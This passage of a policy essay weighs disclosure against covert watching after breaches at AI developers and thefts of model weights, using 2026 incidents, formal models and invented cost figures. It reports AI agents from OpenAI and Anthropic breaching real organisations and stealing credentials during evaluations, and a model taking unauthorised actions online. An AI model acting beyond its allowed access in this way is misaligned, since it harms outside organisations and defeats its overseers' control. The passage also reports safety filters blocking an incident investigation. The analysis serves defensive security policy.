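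Hugging Face nevertheless advised its users to change their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and to check their accounts for recent activity. In 2014, the US Postal Service had waited until it confirmed which employees' details had been stolen. Hugging Face's decision was easier because it had already evicted the intruder, a user can replace a token in minutes, and a false alarm would have done little harm.

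More disclosures followed over the next two weeks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, gives the dates of the attack and of the company's discovery that its agents were probably responsible. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* gives the dates of Anthropic's audit.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
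| 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI makes this public |
| 23 | Anthropic starts to review its own cybersecurity tests and suspends them |
| 24 | Anthropic has identified three breaches, the earliest from April |
| 27 | Anthropic notifies the three organisations |
| 30 | Anthropic announces the breaches |

#### What the announcements brought to light

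The dates alone do not prove that Hugging Face's announcement led OpenAI to suspect its own agents. Anthropic, however, said that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic's audit. The Bloomberg reporters Gallagher, Manson and Robertson wrote that Anthropic had run 141,006 cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude was supposed to have no internet access. In a few, Claude did have access and attacked real organisations that it had misidentified as part of the test. It stole login details and a database from one of them.

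The State of AI reported that two of the three organisations had not noticed that somebody else's model had been in their systems. They might never have found out without the audit.

If OpenAI had stayed silent for 30 days after 21 July, the longest first delay that a listed company can get under the SEC's rule, its example would not have prompted Anthropic before 20 August. Anthropic might have found the breaches in some other way, but it had missed the earliest one since April. It might also have kept running the faulty tests, which could have led to more break-ins.

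Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model then took unauthorised actions online.

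Gregory Allen, a former official at the US Defense Department's AI centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them." He added that nobody knew how widespread such hacking was. A company that hears about a competitor's breach knows what to look for in its own records, and this should also be true when the breach is a theft of model weights.

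Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on Hugging Face's own machines. The company advised others to choose and test such a model before they need it. This preparation would be useful to a developer whose weights had just been stolen, since it might have only hours to read its records.

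#### What speaking cost the companies

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Bloomberg that many security specialists would see Anthropic's error as "sloppy". Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, called the breaches at both developers "negligence". The criticism may be fair, but a developer can avoid it by saying nothing, which gives companies a reason to stay silent that is unrelated to catching anyone.

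Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident the day before, on the grounds that the company was still investigating. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026).

OpenAI released what it knew in stages. On 29 July, the day Fortune (2026) wrote about Hugging Face's own 23-page report, OpenAI added seven points to its first statement. It said in the update that outside specialists were checking its account (OpenAI, 2026). It published fuller findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A developer whose weights had been stolen could likewise announce that somebody had copied the model, then explain how once it had closed the route.

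Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret." His company hosts open models, so it benefits when others favour openness. But the July disclosures partly support him, because one company's announcement led directly to the discovery of breaches at another.

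These breaches provide almost no evidence about the danger of tipping off an intruder. OpenAI came forward the day after it identified its agents as responsible, helped the victim, and could stop the agents itself. A foreign intelligence service would do none of this, and might react to an announcement by hiding its copies of the stolen weights.

### Why three agencies published what they knew

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using distillation to copy the abilities of American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

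The agencies marked the advisory "TLP:CLEAR", a label that lets anyone who receives it share it without restriction, although they could have briefed a few American developers in private. They wrote that they wanted to alert organisations to the campaigns and recommend defences.

A private briefing would probably have missed many of the companies that needed the information. The Chinese firms spread their requests over several developers, cloud providers and resellers, so no single company saw a whole campaign. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* describes one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that developers banned. If such a network sent a hypothetical million requests a day, each account would average only 50, about what one busy customer might send. Developers are more likely to recognise the pattern if they compare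 records with the cloud companies and resellers, as the agencies recommend.

The government also had less to hide because similar accusations were already public. Anthropic had made them in February, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mostly China-based actors in a memo to the heads of federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The companies therefore already knew that American officials were watching for distillation.

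Publication may also have had a political purpose, since a government that wants to justify sanctions in public needs some evidence it can show. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* observes that officials tend to produce documents like this shortly before they discuss sanctions. Just Security published an argument for government action, partly to keep the extracted abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems.

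#### What the agencies gave up

By publishing warning signs, the agencies told the Chinese companies a lot about how to avoid detection. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of these signs, such as accounts that run day and night without the pauses a person would take, and new subscriptions that reach their usage limits almost at once. A distiller that reads the list can add pauses and increase its use more slowly.

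The advisory also lists the models that each company copied and the skills it wanted from them. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. These details may have helped the companies guess where the agencies got their information, although developers could have supplied much of it from their own records.

The agencies also recommended some concealment. They advised developers who suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, so that the copied data is less useful for training. According to Help Net Security, developers can also move suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. Distillers now know that developers may do this, but they don't know which of their accounts have been caught. Developers can keep that secret, which is the most important one, for as long as the distillers don't notice the altered answers.

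This may not be long. The agencies say the Chinese companies were already testing answer quality to detect such countermeasures, and switching automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. Publication therefore probably gave away less than it would have to an unsuspecting opponent, but secretly changing answers may also achieve less.

The Next Web objects that developers would be giving worse answers to customers they suspect, without proof. Even a detector that is usually right could affect many innocent people. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 20,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 19,000 distillers and 49,900 ordinary customers. About 72% of the people receiving worse answers would be innocent, and they could not complain because nobody would have told them.

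CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers are themselves being sued for allegedly training on other people's work without permission. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. Naming the companies therefore caused some diplomatic friction, though probably less than accusing the Chinese government of directing them would have.

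The advisory can't be counted as an example of speaking early, because some of the activity it describes dates from late 2024, nearly two years before publication, and the agencies do not say when they learned of it. Other activity was only a few months old at publication, including Z.AI's alleged copying of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

A distiller has to keep sending requests to the developer, so a public list of warning signs can help developers stop some of the copying. Since a thief who has the weights needs nothing more from the developer, a useful public warning about that theft would need to tell the people the thief might attack what to repair or watch for on their own networks.

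## How should the gain from watching be weighed against misuse of a stolen model?

The US military uses the term *intelligence gain/loss* for the comparison that investigators face, between what a commander learns by leaving a target alone and what he or she loses by doing so. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply it to two situations in their doctrine on cyberspace operations. Before American forces act inside somebody else's network, planners should assess, where practicable, whether the operation could expose a source of intelligence and whether another method would reach the same goal. When a sophisticated state has broken into the military's own network, the comparison may favour "careful observation of the threat while limiting its maneuver". Under the updated doctrine, planners should still coordinate operations with the intelligence agencies for this reason, according to DefenseScoop's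 *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023).

A commander who watches an intruder on a military network is also responsible for the mission that depends on that network. If the intruder is on an AI developer's network, the government would get most of the intelligence, while much of the loss would fall on hospitals, software makers and others who had no part in the decision. Whoever weighs the intelligence against the harm has to make a point of counting their losses.

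### A daily rule

Investigators could make the comparison once a day and keep watching for another day only while

G > q × L + W

Here G is the value of what they expect to learn that day, and q is the chance that another day of watching leads to an irreversible loss, such as a full copy of the weights leaving the network. L is the size of that loss, and W is the harm that a warning today would prevent but a warning tomorrow would not. Since an eviction can fail too, q should include only the extra risk from waiting.

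The losses q × L and W come from different decisions. A developer that watches an intruder but has privately warned everyone at risk still faces q × L but very little W. If it evicts the intruder and tells nobody, it faces only W.

Repeating the comparison daily makes sense because G usually falls as investigators learn more, while q may rise as the intruder explores. But the rule can end a watch too soon when the gain arrives all at once. Suppose police will seize a control server in five days, the seizure is worth $50 million, and each day of waiting costs $6 million. Each of the first four days fails the daily test because it brings no gain, even though the whole wait costs $30 million, less than the seizure is worth. Investigators should then compare the whole wait with the whole gain. They need a date for the seizure, though, because they could otherwise justify waiting forever for a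 gain that is always a few days away.

The cost of tipping off an intruder is a reason to wait only if waiting lowers it, though investigators often treat the cost itself as a reason. The intruder will eventually learn it has been detected, at the latest when the silence ends. If alerting it would cost $30 million both today and in two weeks, waiting doesn't reduce the cost. If two weeks of mapping footholds would cut the cost to $10 million, waiting saves $20 million, so G should include about $1.4 million a day. The cost can also grow, for example if the intruder adds footholds faster than the defenders find them.

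### What formal models recommend

#### Using a secret that may work only once

A defender who has detected an intruder without the intruder noticing has an advantage that the defender may be able to use only once. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) studied the attacker's version of this problem: when a state should use a secret way into an enemy's computers, given that using it may reveal it.

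They describe the secret by two probabilities. *Stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still work next time if the attacker uses it now. *Persistence*, P, is the chance that it will still work if the attacker holds back. The attacker knows what is at stake today and how often higher stakes occur, but not when they will next occur. The best policy is to use the secret whenever the stakes reach a certain threshold. In slightly different notation from theirs, the secret is then worth

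V = uA / (1 − wP + uw(P − S))

where u is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, A is the average gain when they do, and w is how much a gain one period later is worth compared with the same gain now.

In their example, a die roll sets the stakes from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9. With a Persistence of 80% and a Stealth of 40%, the attacker does best by acting on any roll of 3 or more, which makes the secret worth 5.77. If Persistence is only 10% and Stealth 5%, the attacker should act on any roll. If the stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold in the 80% case rises to a roll of 4. Waiting for higher stakes therefore makes sense when using the secret would probably destroy it, when the secret would otherwise last, and when rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. The FBI's ability to impersonate Snake met the first two conditions, since the Russians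 would have changed the program once they knew.

The comparison is weaker for a defender watching an intruder near model weights. By waiting, Axelrod and Iliev's attacker risks only that the secret will expire, but a defender who waits can lose files every day. They also assume that today's stakes can't be used to predict tomorrow's, but an intruder who has reached a server next to the weights today is much more likely to reach the weights tomorrow.

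Their formula is more informative about the thief. Copied weights still work after the thief has used them, so Stealth is almost as high as Persistence. When the two are equal, the formula reduces to uA / (1 − wP), which is highest if the thief uses the model whatever the stakes. A thief that could use the model without exposing itself would have little reason to wait, so a warning is likely to be worth most in the first days after the theft.

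#### How long to keep an intruder among decoys

*Optimal Timing in Dynamic and Robust Attacker Engagement During Advanced Persistent Threats* (Pawlick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) is the closest formal match to the daily rule. In its model, an intruder wanders between real machines and *honeypots*, decoy machines built for study, without knowing which is which. The defender learns at a steady rate while the intruder is on a honeypot and loses at a steady rate while the intruder is on a real machine. The defender can learn only a limited amount in total.

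They found that the defender should let the intruder stay on a honeypot until there is nothing left to learn, but should evict it from a real machine as soon as what remains to be learned falls below a threshold.

An invented example shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose the intruder moves once a day and 60% of the machines are real. From a real machine, it takes an average of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 days to reach a honeypot. If the intruder does 2 points of damage on each of those days, waiting leads to 5 points of damage. If running the honeypot uses up a tenth of the value of what the defender learns there, waiting is worthwhile only if at least 5 / 0.9, or about 5.6 points, remain to be learned. With 95% real machines, the average wait is 20 days, and under the same assumptions the defender should always evict the intruder from a real machine at once. Most companies have few decoys, so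 they are closer to the 95% case.

Pawlick and colleagues simulated five attacks on a network with 16 real machines and 4 honeypots. In one, the intruder spent a long time on real machines and the defender suffered heavy losses, even though the defender's policy was the best on average. A company that faces many small intrusions can accept a few bad results, but a developer may have only one set of weights worth stealing. The model used by Pawlick and colleagues doesn't include a single loss that ends the game.

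*Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) accounts for the risks that an intruder recognises the decoys or escapes from them into the real network. In its model, the defender can evict the intruder, passively record its activity, or interact with it a little or a lot. More interaction teaches the defender more but takes more resources. In the paper's example, heavy interaction was worth the resources only on the decoy database, the intruder's main target.

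They concluded that a small chance of escape was worth accepting for better intelligence. But they assumed the defender always knows where the intruder is, and they capped the possible gains and losses. Their best policy kept the intruder among the decoys 91% of the time. Over a two-week watch, the other 9% comes to about 30 hours, which is longer than a thief with a 100-megabit connection would need to copy a terabyte of weights.

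#### How sure to be before acting

Defenders often do not know whether there is an intruder, or where. In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2021) modeled a defender who sees only alerts and login attempts and can take only one action, blocking all outside access. Blocking stops an intruder but also cuts off customers. Hammar and Stadler proved that this defender should block access once the estimated probability of an intrusion passes a threshold.

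They chose the values themselves. Each 30-second step of normal service earned 10 points, each step under attack lost 100, and blocking access earned 100 points during an attack but lost 100 if there was none. The chance that an attack began in a given step was 20%. If the defender ignores new alerts and looks only one step ahead, these values give a threshold of about 36%. Raising the loss per step from 100 to 10,000 lowers the threshold to 0.5%, which means the defender should cut off its customers even when there is almost certainly no attack.

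In Hammar and Stadler's simulations, however, a defender that blocked access at the first alert did so too early 80% of the time. The simulations gave the defender no credit for intelligence gained from watching, and Hammar and Stadler noted that a single all-or-nothing action was unrealistic. Their follow-up, *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021), allows several actions in succession. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2025) includes a version of that work, in which the best strategies again use thresholds. A developer could also respond in stages, for example by disconnecting the weights on slight suspicion and rebuilding the whole network only on strong evidence.

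### Three cases with invented numbers

Every number below is invented, because there is no confirmed theft of frontier weights to draw on. Measuring intelligence and public harm in dollars is also artificial, but it puts both on one scale.

| | Intruder far from the weights | Intruder with a path to the weights | Weights already copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, first day's intelligence gain | $2 million | $5 million | $1 million |
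| q, chance of irreversible loss per day | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 0 |
| L, size of that loss | $10 billion | $10 billion | Already suffered |
| q × L | $0.1 million | $100 million | 0 |
| W, harm a warning would prevent per day | $0.1 million | $0.1 million | $20 million |
| Total cost of waiting a day | $0.2 million | $100.1 million | $20 million |

In the first case, the intruder is on a server that handles job applications and has no known route to the weights. If the daily gain falls by 10% a day, it stays above $0.2 million for 22 days, so the developer can reasonably watch for about three weeks. This is similar to the result of the earlier calculation about footholds.

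In the second case, the intruder has the password of an engineer who can open the weights. The expected cost of waiting one day is 20 times the value of what investigators expect to learn, and over two weeks the chance of a theft would reach 13%. The developer should close the route immediately. Even if that alerted the intruder and ended the watch, investigators would lose future learning worth at most $50 million, half the expected cost of leaving the route open for one day. The $50 million is the total value of learning that starts at $5 million a day and falls by 10% each day, forever.

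In the third case, the harm from the thief's use of the model is counted in W, so the zero in the table doesn't mean that the danger has passed. On these figures, the harm from a day of silence is 20 times the gain.

The third answer changes if investigators have a real chance of destroying every copy. Suppose they could do so within three days, but only if the thief suspected nothing, and that this would prevent $5 billion of future harm. A 10% chance of success would be worth $500 million, more than the $60 million cost of three days of silence, so they should wait. A 1% chance would be worth only $50 million, so they should warn people instead. The break-even chance is 1.2%, but this calculation leaves out the risks of deleting files in a foreign government's data centre.

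W also falls with time because a warning, like Kaseya's decryption key, becomes less useful once the damage is done. After three months of silence, the rule might show that another day would do very little harm, because the thief has already attacked the easiest targets. Investigators should therefore estimate the harm from the whole silence at the start, or their own delay will make further delay seem less harmful.

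### When the size of the loss is a guess

The estimate of L should include only the harm a thief could do with the stolen model beyond what the thief could do with a freely available one. This difference can shrink quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was considered too dangerous for general release. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that, in September, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also called Z.AI, was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete software exploits. A thief who stole Mythos Preview in April would have had a rare hacking tool, but by September anyone could download a similar model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

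People are already using free models to cause harm. The committee cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese AI tool powered by a DeepSeek model in breaches of large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Those breaches didn't require stolen weights, so L shouldn't include similar ones.

The hardest part of L to estimate is the chance of a catastrophe, which investigators can't determine from past thefts. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that a theft would cause $1 billion of harm, a 9% chance of $10 billion and a 1% chance of $1 trillion. The expected loss is $11.8 billion, and 85% of it comes from the 1% chance. If they lower that chance to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $2.8 billion, and if they raise it to 2%, the expected loss rises to $21.8 billion.

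How much the choice between the low and high estimates matters depends on where the intruder is. If the intruder is far from the weights, investigators can watch for 27 days on the low estimate and 18 on the high one, so the argument about catastrophe changes the plan by nine days. If the intruder has a path to the weights, the developer should act at once on either estimate. Between these cases, the choice of estimate can decide whether to keep watching. Suppose another day of watching would gain $5 million and carry a 1 in 2,000 chance of theft. The expected loss for that day would be $1.4 million on the low estimate, so investigators would keep watching, but $10.9 million on the high one, so they would stop.

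Doubt about the intruder's position matters more. Suppose the developer in the first case thinks there is a 5% chance that the intruder has a path to the weights that its staff have missed. With L at $10 billion, the expected loss rises from $0.1 million a day to $5.1 million, well above the $2 million gain. The developer would have to be more than 98% sure that no such path existed before even one day of watching made sense. Hammar and Stadler describe this kind of threshold. A company whose engineers, cloud suppliers and automated systems all have some access to the weights would find it very hard to reach.

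Investigators could object that a large enough L makes any watch look reckless, and that G should also count the large losses watching might prevent. Watching might reveal, for example, that the same group is about to steal another developer's model. If each day had a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a $10 billion theft elsewhere, it would add $0.1 million to G and cancel out the intruder's threat to the weights in the first case. The objection is fair, but in the second case each day would need nearly a 1-in-100 chance of preventing such a theft, and investigators who claimed a chance that high should be able to name the company in danger.

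### Cutting the path while leaving the intruder elsewhere

A developer that can make q very small does not have to settle the argument about L. It could disconnect the weights from every machine the intruder has touched, replace the keys that open them, and limit outgoing traffic in hardware, while leaving the intruder on the job-applications server. This resembles the doctrine's idea of watching a threat while restricting its movement.

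The intruder may notice that keys have changed, but is less likely to realize it has been discovered if the developer replaces everybody's keys on the same night and announces routine maintenance, or if the developer already replaces keys every month.

Investigators would object that they learn most from what the intruder does near the weights. Its attempts to get in show what it wants, which passwords it has and perhaps where it plans to send the file. Investigators can still learn some of this by using decoy weights. They may also say that a blocked intruder will go quiet and become harder to remove. That is a real loss, but in the second case above it would have to cost more than $100 million a day to justify leaving the path to the weights open.

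Cutting the known route reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, because the developer may have missed other routes. The staff should search for those too, and decide how long they can watch based on how sure they are that none remain.

### Whom to warn, and in what order

Once someone has copied the weights, telling only some people can reduce W without ending secrecy all at once. It makes sense to start with those who can prevent the most harm per additional person told. In the table, each person has an invented 1-in-1,000 chance of revealing the secret within a month, independently of the others.

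| Next to be told | What they could do | People who know | Chance of a leak within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security agencies | Compare the intruder with other cases and look for signs that somebody is using the model | 30 | 3% |
| Other AI developers | Search for the same intruder and close the same weakness | 80 | 8% |
| Makers of critical software | Find and repair flaws that the stolen model could find | 280 | 24% |
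| Allied governments | Protect their own networks and look for the stolen copy | 580 | 44% |
| The public | Install repairs and prepare for attacks | Everybody | Certain |

The independence assumption could overstate or understate the risk of a leak. More than 300 victims knew about the FBI's access to Hive without exposing it, while Microsoft's private warnings about Exchange may have leaked within days. One careless organisation can also reveal the secret, whatever its individual staff do.

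*Security agencies* can act on news of the theft without telling anyone else. The FBI may recognise the control server, and the NSA may be able to watch the thief abroad. CISA knows which industries are least prepared for an attack. Counterintelligence officers might object to telling CISA because its job includes warning other people, but a handful of its staff could start planning without publishing anything.

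*Other developers* need to know because the same intruder may be in their networks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2012) manual on handling incidents similarly says that telling peer organisations about an incident can help them protect their own systems in advance. Investigators have a strong objection, which is that a written warning would tip off the intruder if it is already reading a competitor's email. Investigators could instead tell one security manager at each company in person, and give them a list of things to search for without naming the victim. But competitors would probably guess the victim's name, and they have a commercial reason to leak the news.

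*Makers of critical software*, such as operating systems and hospital equipment, may need weeks to repair the flaws a stolen model could find. They might not hurry if the flaw reports don't mention the theft. If they know about it, they can assign more people and issue the most important repairs first. Investigators could object that a sudden run of patches would warn the thief, who might then rush to exploit the remaining flaws or attack anyone slow to install the patches, as happened with Exchange. The makers could instead include the repairs in their normal monthly updates, though this would leave some flaws open for longer.

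*Allied governments* are among the likely targets, and some may have access to the thief's systems, as the Dutch had in Moscow. They could also check whether anyone has rented chips in their countries to run the model. Investigators would worry about losing control of the information, since each government has ministers, agencies and perhaps a parliament to inform. Investigators could start by telling one intelligence service that can help, and tell the others later. If the stolen model is already being used to attack an ally's ministry, they should tell that ally's government first.

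Private warnings leave out most of the people who could be harmed. A small hospital will not be on anyone's list of whom to warn, and it may have no reason to install a repair quickly unless it hears that the danger is unusual. *The public* therefore needs to know once private warnings have done most of what they can, or once a leak is so likely that there is little secrecy left to protect. A public warning cannot be taken back, which is a good reason to give private warnings first, but the harm to someone who was never warned may also be permanent.

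### Limits on silence

A daily rule depends on somebody applying it honestly. Investigators see what they learn from an intruder, but the harm usually happens elsewhere, to people they haven't met. Limits agreed at the start could correct for this imbalance.

The simplest limit is a fixed end date. In the first case, the developer and investigators could agree on 22 days, after which the developer would evict the intruder and tell anyone affected. For copied weights, the first limit should be a few days, far less than the 120 available under the SEC's rule. Investigators could fairly object that any date is arbitrary. A foreign court might need one more week to approve a seizure, and an intruder that knew the usual limit could stay idle until it passed. The agreement could therefore allow an extension, but only if the investigators named a specific gain and the date they expected it.

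The parties could also agree to end the silence early if, for example, the intruder reaches a machine connected to the weights, investigators lose sight of the intruder for a day, or somebody attacks a hospital with what looks like the stolen model. In 2014, the personnel office evicted its first intruder for a similar reason, after seeing keystroke loggers on administrators' computers.

An intruder with a 10-gigabit connection could copy a terabyte in 13 minutes. That is too fast for people to meet and decide what to do, so the developer would need equipment that disconnects the weights automatically. Investigators would object that false alarms could ruin a good operation. If an alarm went off by mistake on 2% of days, a 22-day watch would have a 36% chance of ending early. In the first case, though, even a false alarm at the start would lose only about $14 million of net gain, while a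 theft would cost more than 700 times as much.

Outside review is better suited to slower decisions. An official with the right clearance and no part in the investigation could look at the daily estimates, argue for the people who hadn't been told, and order investigators to tell them. The reviewer could also compare forecasts with results. If investigators had expected to identify three control servers in a week and found none, they should lower their next estimate of G.

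Investigators might object that a reviewer would be slow, would know too little about the intruder, and could leak. The risk of a leak is the weakest objection, since one careful official adds very little to it. Speed matters more, so the developer should be free to disconnect the weights or evict the intruder without asking the reviewer first. A stronger objection is that the reviewer might end every watch too soon, because the public would blame the reviewer for a disaster but would never hear about an arrest that was missed. Recording the lost intelligence as carefully as the harm to victims would help, because a later inspector could then criticise the reviewer for ending a watch too early as well as too late.
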